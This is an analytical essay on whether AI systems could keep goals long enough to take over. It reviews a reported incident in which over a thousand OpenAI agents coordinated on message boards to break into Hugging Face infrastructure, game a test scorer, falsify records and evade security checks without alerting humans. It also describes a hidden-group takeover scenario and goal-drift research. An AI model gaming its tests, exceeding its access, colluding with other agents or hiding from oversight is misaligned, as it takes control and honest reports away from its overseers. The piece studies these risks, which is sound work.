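Some of the group's research required an agent to risk its own chance of passing. The founder's successor appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter authorised an experiment only if the volunteer would "accept permadeath". Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs, some after sending back useful information.

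An agent that was about to stop had little to lose by volunteering, and many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the answer. Even so, one agent with a very large budget remaining agreed to volunteer after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". But the agent that had proposed the scorer experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because the experiment might have kept it from passing.

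A group that can sacrifice its members in this way can take risks that a single long-lived agent would avoid, and it depends much less on any one member staying loyal. But it still needs some agents to persist long enough to start and organise the work, and in this case OpenAI had trained a model to do that.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran what OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model", a research system that it never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of similar scale. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities, and found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they worked. The founder posted its first request for help about seven hours after discovering that it could write to the package store. A model that gave up on an impossible task after an hour might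 never have posted that request.

Individual persistence therefore helped the group persist. OpenAI also trained the model to collaborate, so the incident can't show how much persistence and collaboration each contributed.

### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues had records of just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine the earlier events in training or what agents did after 13 July. They also could not run the internal model, so they could not test what it would have done in other circumstances.

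The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents in the incident had also tried to evade automated security checks and falsify records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer. Small falsifications appeared in about 7% of the transcripts.

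The evidence about motives comes from one of these automated analyses, which covered 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysis could list several motives per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Useful credentials or shared infrastructure in general | 66 |
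| An assignment or an agreed division of work | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

If these figures are roughly right, most agents joined because they were already trying to pass and saw a method on the board that might work, not because another agent told them to. Although agents picked up the method from each other, their goal came mostly from the test.

### Who takes responsibility in a group?

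Almost every agent that encountered the attack joined it, although many wrote that it was outside their task or possibly unethical. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

A large human conspiracy is usually fragile because any member might talk. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of reporting the others, there would have been only a 5% chance that none did. Each agent's real chance of reporting was probably lower than 1 in 400, although it might have been higher if the agents had known of an easy way to reach someone. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their job.

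Experiments with ordinary teams of agents found something similar. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The groups did better on business goals but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause. In one of its tests, either a single agent or a manager with eight programmers wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but doing both was impossible.

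The teams sacrificed more patients to save money than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. With two other models it was about 35 points lower, and with the two least capable it was 1 and 5 points lower. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it, and these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. However, on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points.

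Srinivasan and colleagues studied how responsibility for safety gets lost, but a hostile plan might have the same problem. If every agent does only its own part, nobody may notice that the parts no longer serve the original goal. The most reliable remedy in the experiments was to put one agent in charge of the overall goal and give everyone a document describing it. A group chat alone did not reliably help. In the Hugging Face incident, the founder's successor appointed agents to lead particular projects and the board held a written record, so the group had found a rough version of this remedy.

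The comparison is limited because the experiments used only Claude models, in teams whose members had a legitimate shared assignment, and did not test whether a group could keep a goal for weeks. Still, the experiments suggest that several thousand agents with the same goal won't automatically act as one very long-lived agent, and that someone has to maintain the goal.

### Would the plan survive the end of the task?

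In a separate incident that lasted much longer than the attack on Hugging Face, agents believed to be OpenAI's took over an obscure German-language programming wiki and used it as a message board for about six weeks. TechSpot reports that researchers reconstructed around 18,000 posts, and *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the posts carried 3,700 different names the agents had chosen. That is only about five posts per name, so the board lasted far longer than most agents' involvement in it.

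Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that these agents were working on some kind of web research benchmark. New agents kept arriving with similar questions, which gave them a reason to read the board and add to it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more such sites.

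Six weeks is long enough for some of the shorter takeover scenarios. But a plan to answer test questions is much easier to sustain than a plan to take over. Each agent could contribute something useful in one visit, and it hardly mattered if half of them forgot the purpose afterwards.

Neither incident shows what a group would do once its task had ended. In July the group shrank because many agents stopped running, probably after something outside the group shut them down, and not because they abandoned the project. Some of the agents still running when Hugging Face cancelled their credentials decided to wait. A better test would be to give the same agents an unrelated task and see whether any returned to the old project.

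An agent that cares only about passing today's test has no reason to work on a plan that will succeed next year. A shared task could therefore sustain a plan for months only if the company kept assigning that task, much as competition keeps recreating the pressure to automate in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Companies do reuse benchmarks, and nearly every training task is scored in some way. If agents gained lasting control of the scoring system, that control would help every later run pass, so new agents might maintain it without being persuaded to.

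That would still fall far short of wanting to take over the world. The agents would also have to care about future runs as well as their own, or the group would have to acquire aims that no operator had given it. Agents showed faint signs of the first in July, when they helped others at some disadvantage to themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries about the second. He argues in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that private communication channels help agents form groups and could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals of their own.

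### More than halfway to takeover?

Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal assessment that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with cases from six months earlier, in which single agents had typically altered a test or looked up its answers. This time, more than a thousand agents had run research projects that outlasted individual members. She thought another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception might lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company.

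She expected the leading agents to be capable of setting up such a group within about six months, by early 2027. A takeover would come later. The hidden group would weaken the systems meant to find it and recruit each new, more capable model. As the company gave more of its work to AI, the group would gradually gain control of the company and of the next models it trained. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on those models, the group could then seize power.

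The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and Cotra doubted that the next group would be as easy to catch. She told Patel that this might be the clearest warning anyone ever gets.

Several critics reject the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said in July that the AI had done what OpenAI asked and had simply cheated (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The full investigations, published later, showed that OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and that many of them knew they were going beyond their instructions. Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). Higgins argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI failed to restrict its agents properly and that they followed a logical path to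 an outside server.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case. It describes 64 days of ordinary management failures, beginning on 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board, and they advised that the test could continue. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had gained administrator access. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues see no evidence that anyone would have been unable to control the agents.

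They are probably right that OpenAI could have stopped this group, because it relied on OpenAI to run its members, and the attack collapsed when most of them stopped. But it is worrying that people discovered parts of the problem several times and let the work go on, since the hazard that ends a plan is the chance that people act on what they discover. A group inside a company that depended more on its agents might expect even more patience.

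OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages between agents. In its follow-up tests, its normal product instructions reduced agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about customers' agents, but Cotra is mainly concerned about the agents that companies use for their own research, often with fewer safeguards.

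Her estimate of "more than 50%" is a judgement about how many more jumps of this kind it would take, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The agents had made striking progress in organising themselves but much less towards a lasting goal, since nearly all of them wanted to pass a test and none had to hold that aim for more than a few days.

The hidden group in her scenario would have a harder task, because each new model would arrive with its own training and its own work. The group would have to pass on its aim instead of relying on a test to recreate it. If the company introduced a new model every two months, a two-year plan would involve about 12 such transfers, and each would have to succeed more than 99% of the time for the plan to have a 90% chance. The group could improve its odds by approaching many copies of each model, but more copies could then report it. If it approached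 1,000 copies and each had a 1 in 400 chance of reporting the group, there would be a 92% chance of at least one report.

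## How persistent are current AI systems, and does persistence grow with capability?

A quick takeover matters most to an AI that is powerful but may not hold a goal for long. If every AI strong enough to defeat humanity could also hold a goal for years, a wide capability margin would still save it time, but it would not need to hurry to finish before losing its goal. The thesis therefore matters most in practice if capability can grow without goal persistence, and researchers have made opposite predictions about whether it will.

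### Two predictions about smarter systems

Nate Soares, who wrote the story of Sable with Yudkowsky, argues that skill at long tasks and goal-directedness are almost the same thing. Any long project runs into obstacles, and an AI that switched to something new at each one would rarely finish. An AI that does finish must therefore keep returning to its goal. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behavioural sense, which leaves open whether the AI feels anything. The AI need not want what its developers trained it to produce. Human wants, for example, helped our ancestors have children, but humans with those wants later invented birth control.

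Christiano thought Soares had overstated the connection between skill at long tasks and wanting things. An AI can be good at working out which action would best achieve a result without wanting that result, because it could answer the same question about a different result a minute later. Another researcher gave the example of people supervising a six-month project by rating each hour of the AI's work. The AI might learn to produce work that impresses the raters, while only the people running the project would have the six-month goal. Christiano did expect more capable AIs to be more likely to want something, such as reward, but he did not think skill at long tasks was the main reason.

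Even if Soares is right, his argument covers only part of the capability margin. An AI that can plan and finish long projects would be persistent, but an AI could also gain a large margin without being good at long projects, through speed, running many copies of itself, or controlling an army that somebody else built.

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He pointed out that humans are the cleverest animals and constantly undermine their own plans. To test the idea, he asked five volunteers to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence. Most of the volunteers had a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less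 coherent.

This was a small opinion survey, and the volunteers disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have found a clever animal's aims harder to identify and mistaken that for a lack of aims.

Even if the hypothesis were true, intelligent AI could still be harmful. Sohl-Dickstein noted that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it uses coherently. If an AI's ability tripled while that share fell from 80% to 40%, it would still be 50% more effective. Such an AI might also fit the thesis, with a large capability margin and weak goal persistence.

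### Do AI failures become less consistent?

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to turn the hypothesis into a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one. Variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0, when the AI makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

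Suppose four AIs have to set a thermostat to 20 degrees.

| AI | Settings over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 17 half the time, 23 half the time | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 22 half the time, 24 half the time | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| D | 19.9 half the time, 20.1 half the time | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

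A behaves as if it wanted a warmer room, which is how an AI with the wrong goal might look. B has no consistent preference and is just unreliable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about safety, such as how the AI would respond to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 answered differently almost every time.

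In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although the two groups had similar accuracy. They found the same pattern in programming tasks when they split attempts by the number of actions.

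Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Compared with smaller models, their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent or about the same on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy.

In the experiment closest to testing goal persistence, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there reliably.

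Some of the inconsistency was easy to remove. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, without changing the bias. Letting models reason for longer by default also helped a little, except with Sonnet 4. An agent acting in the world often cannot average over several attempts because it cannot undo its actions and try again.

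Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of an unintended goal. In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted reading French poetry. They also warn that an AI might coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it.

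### What this kind of incoherence leaves out

A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the term "incoherence" had misled readers because its technical meaning differs so much from its ordinary one. An AI with a tiny error can have an error-incoherence near 100%, like D in the thermostat example, and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure.

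The critic also thought that the original paper had emphasised the few cases in which larger models were less coherent, even though coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most experiments. The small models imitating a program were biased because they lacked skill, so their bias was poor evidence about an AI that is skilled but has the wrong goal.

One of the paper's authors agreed with some of this and said they would revise the work. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and distinguished it from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single attempt are related, neither of which they had studied. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

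For a takeover, the consistency of errors within a single attempt matters more than their consistency across attempts. Suppose an AI carries out a complete sabotage plan in one attempt out of ten and behaves perfectly in the other nine. If sabotage counts as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the average is 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. The AI's error-incoherence is therefore 90%, even though it follows its plan from beginning to end whenever it has one.

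Commenters also objected that variety in behaviour can be a sign of skill, since a good poker player bluffs at random, and that an AI hiding its aims during testing would look friendly and slightly erratic, whatever it intended. One commenter defended the paper's reasoning, arguing that a highly capable AI with a settled wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time because it would know which action served that goal best. Random failures would therefore count against its having such a goal. One critic doubted that the experiments say much about superhuman AI, and the paper's defender agreed that the evidence was extremely weak.

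Most of these objections don't undermine the finding about longer reasoning. It gives some reason to expect that copies of an AI working separately on a long, difficult plan would go wrong in different ways, but it doesn't show how long any one copy would keep its goal.

### How easily do AI agents drift from their goals?

Goal-drift experiments measure that more directly. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), AI agents managed a simulated investment fund. Each agent had instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and had to trade one off against the other when choosing shares. News stories and emails from investors then pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to change.

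The drift score compares the agent's investments under pressure with those it makes without pressure. If it normally puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal but only 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. With simple instructions to maximise profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted the most. When instructed to pursue their goal and ignore everything else, they hardly drifted.

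In a harder version, agents were instructed to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to their main one. An AI attempting a takeover would need the same ability, since it might spend months making money before turning to anything else. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing the temporary goal for only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the shares they had bought for the temporary goal than at choosing new ones.

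Arike and colleagues then investigated what caused the drift. When they filled the gap with meaningless text of the same length, agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. Agents drifted more when they filled the record with nonsensical replies that appeared to come from the agent. This suggested that agents tend to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

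Newer models resist pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the old GPT-4o mini drifted during 30 quarters of pressure.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. After GPT-4o mini had run the fund for 30 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued its drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In the harder version, where the temporary goal lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did. Others put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong shares they had inherited.

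Hand-offs could damage a takeover plan, because a successor might adopt its predecessor's mistakes. But they could also help the plan spread, because if an AI's notes showed it working towards a hostile goal, a successor might continue pursuing that goal without anyone persuading it.

Another experiment suggests how an old goal might survive new instructions. After 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. To the operator, they had failed to follow the new goal, but they had kept the earlier one despite an instruction to drop it.

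These results don't show a simple relationship between persistence and capability. The newer models were steadier as a group, but the small GPT-5-mini recovered better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reasoning helped some models more than others. Training seems to matter at least as much as general ability. A similar experiment with hospital patients instead of shares suggested the effect of inherited drift also depends heavily on the setting.

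There is no agreed test for goal persistence in AI systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several proposed measures of goal drift, all at an early stage, and notes that testers still struggle to distinguish drift from sensible adaptation. For example, an officer who changes plans after receiving new intelligence has not abandoned the mission.

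### Staying on a task for hours

The fund experiments involve pressure but little work. Business simulations run for longer. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that went off course, and "meltdowns", in which the agent got stuck on something irrelevant, were only one of several kinds of failure. The failures were not clearly linked to the agent's context window filling up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented them.

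Many agents replace older parts of their record with a summary when it grows too long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that this can silently erase some of the information the agent was carrying. For an AI with a secret plan, a summary that recorded the plan would also reveal it to anyone who read the file.

More recent agents have stayed on task through much larger projects. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on 108 computer games, which the agents had to build from an empty folder using a written description of 2,500 to 5,100 words. The median build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours, depending on the model. Builds averaged about 1,000 calls to the model, and the longest used more than 14,000.

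The development logs showed that agents rarely lost track of the goal. They had more trouble doing the work well. Their games were still far from complete, and the best model scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether a game worked as described.

The conditions made persistence easier, because the agents had a detailed description of the intended result and nobody pressed them to make something else. Even so, models from several companies appear able to work steadily on an assigned goal for a few hours.

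### What do METR's time horizons measure?

METR's task time horizons are the best-known evidence that AI can handle longer work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

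METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If that pace continued from the 12-hour figure, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in mid-2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in autumn 2028. The confidence interval around the 12-hour figure alone spans about 16 months of progress at that rate.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler varied METR's assumptions about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the horizon can also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from three minutes to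 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at programming, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

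Horizons may also be much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmark scores with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR stresses that its time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can act alone. Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not show how long an AI keeps a goal.

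METR's tasks also make persistence easier than a takeover plan would. METR gives the AI written instructions, and the AI can succeed by following them. It needs the goal only until the task ends. An AI with a hidden goal would have to keep it through thousands of unrelated tasks, with nothing in its instructions to remind it. It would also have to decide when to act, which a test with a fixed starting time doesn't require.

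An AI could therefore finish a year-long project and have no goal left the next day. An AI with a ten-minute horizon could also hold a value for as long as its developers keep using the same model. A chatbot that refuses to help with poisons will usually refuse again in its next conversation, because training put the refusal into the model and every new copy starts with it.

### Goals that come from training

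A goal built into a model in this way might last much longer than the written goals in most experiments. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), which tested three models as programmers, provides some evidence for this. When instructions conflicted with strongly held values such as security or privacy, the models readily dropped the instructions but were much slower to give up the values. They tended to violate the instructions more over time, particularly when comments in the code contained arguments for the value.

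The worrying case for takeover would be a model trained into a hostile goal as firmly as into a concern for privacy. The model would keep that goal without notes, even if an interruption made it lose its place in a plan. New copies could then form a new plan to pursue the goal. Developers could still remove the goal by retraining the model or replacing it with a different one.

AI developers' reports about their own models are only partly reassuring. Amodei reported that current models do not single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, but he expects some of their unwanted behaviour to be persistent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no sign of a lasting goal beyond their test score, but OpenAI had deliberately trained the model that most of them ran on to be persistent.

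The usual experiments would not find a dangerous goal, so the absence of a known one is weaker evidence than it may seem. Arike and colleagues studied only goals they had given the agents in writing. They point to other research in which models sometimes resisted changes to their values without being told to, and recommend studying whether such goals drift in the same way. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only on tasks with a known correct result, so their method cannot yet detect a hidden goal in open-ended work.

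Menon and colleagues also note that the risk from deception is limited because current agents fail to hold goals over long periods. Research that makes agents more resistant to drift helps their users but would also help a deceptive agent. Companies have strong commercial reasons to continue this research, so the limit may not last.

### Would sloppy work spoil a takeover?

When AI systems do work that is hard to check, they sometimes produce something that looks finished but isn't. In an online discussion of AI that aims mainly to appear successful, a sceptic asked why the same sloppiness would not ruin a takeover. He compared such an AI to Elizabeth Holmes, who deceived investors in her blood-testing company for years but never had a product that worked. Equipping a robot army would involve many purchases and judgements that are hard to check, and other AIs might try to cheat the buyer.

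Recent tests support his description of current AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI expects of its employees. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

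His opponent replied that it depends on why the work is sloppy. If an AI lacks the ability to do better, its takeover would suffer too. If it could do better but sees no benefit in putting more effort into a report, and it does care about power, then its poor reports are weak evidence of how carefully it would plan a takeover. He thought current models were sloppy for both reasons.

The sceptic also had a much more capable AI in mind, one that could run all the research and manufacturing for a robot army stronger than the armed forces of early 2026. Such an AI could not be careless in this way. It is also easier to check that a robot army works than that a philosophical argument is sound, so training could improve AI much faster at building robot armies than at philosophy. He accepted that AI might eventually become superhuman at tasks that are hard to check, but expected this kind of sloppiness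 to have disappeared by then.

The size of an AI's capability margin affects how much hard-to-check work a takeover requires. Suppose an AI makes the right choice in 90% of decisions that depend on judgement. In a long conspiracy with 20 such decisions, any of which could ruin it, the AI has a 12% chance of getting them all right. In a seizure that needs only three, the chance is 73%. An AI that already commanded an army would also benefit from years of testing, in which its developers would have found and corrected many of its mistakes.

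Sloppiness is therefore a good reason to doubt that something like current AI could carry out a slow takeover, but a weaker reason to doubt a quick takeover by an AI with extensive access. Sloppiness is also more a problem with the quality of the work than with the stability of the goal, since the agents that built unfinished games had the right goal throughout.

### Hours, days and months

Goal persistence no longer looks like a serious obstacle to a plan lasting a few hours. The agents that built games worked on an assigned goal for about that long and seldom lost it. An AI that could seize power in an afternoon would probably be persistent enough to do so, if it had that goal.

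There is less evidence about persistence over several days, and most of it comes from agents whose circumstances kept reminding them of the goal. Bai and colleagues mention earlier work in which coding agents developed whole applications over multiple days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept up a shared effort for days, although many of them joined partway through and formed the same aim in response to the same test. In neither case did the agents have to remember a goal through unrelated work.

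There is almost no direct evidence on whether current AI systems can keep a goal for months or years, and tests lasting a few hours cannot supply it. If an AI kept its goal in all of 400 five-hour runs, the true chance of losing it could still be as high as 1 in 133 per run. If that risk stays constant over time, as in Ord's original model, the goal's half-life might be only 19 days of continuous work. A one-year plan would need a half-life of about six and a half years for a 90% chance of success. Showing this with five-hour runs would take about 50,000 runs without a failure.

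A model with a perfect record in such a test could therefore have a goal that lasts three weeks or one that lasts a century. A long plan can also be disrupted by retraining, replacement and hand-offs to other models, none of which happen in a five-hour run. In experiments with a hand-off, many models followed the previous agent's example instead of the goal in their instructions.
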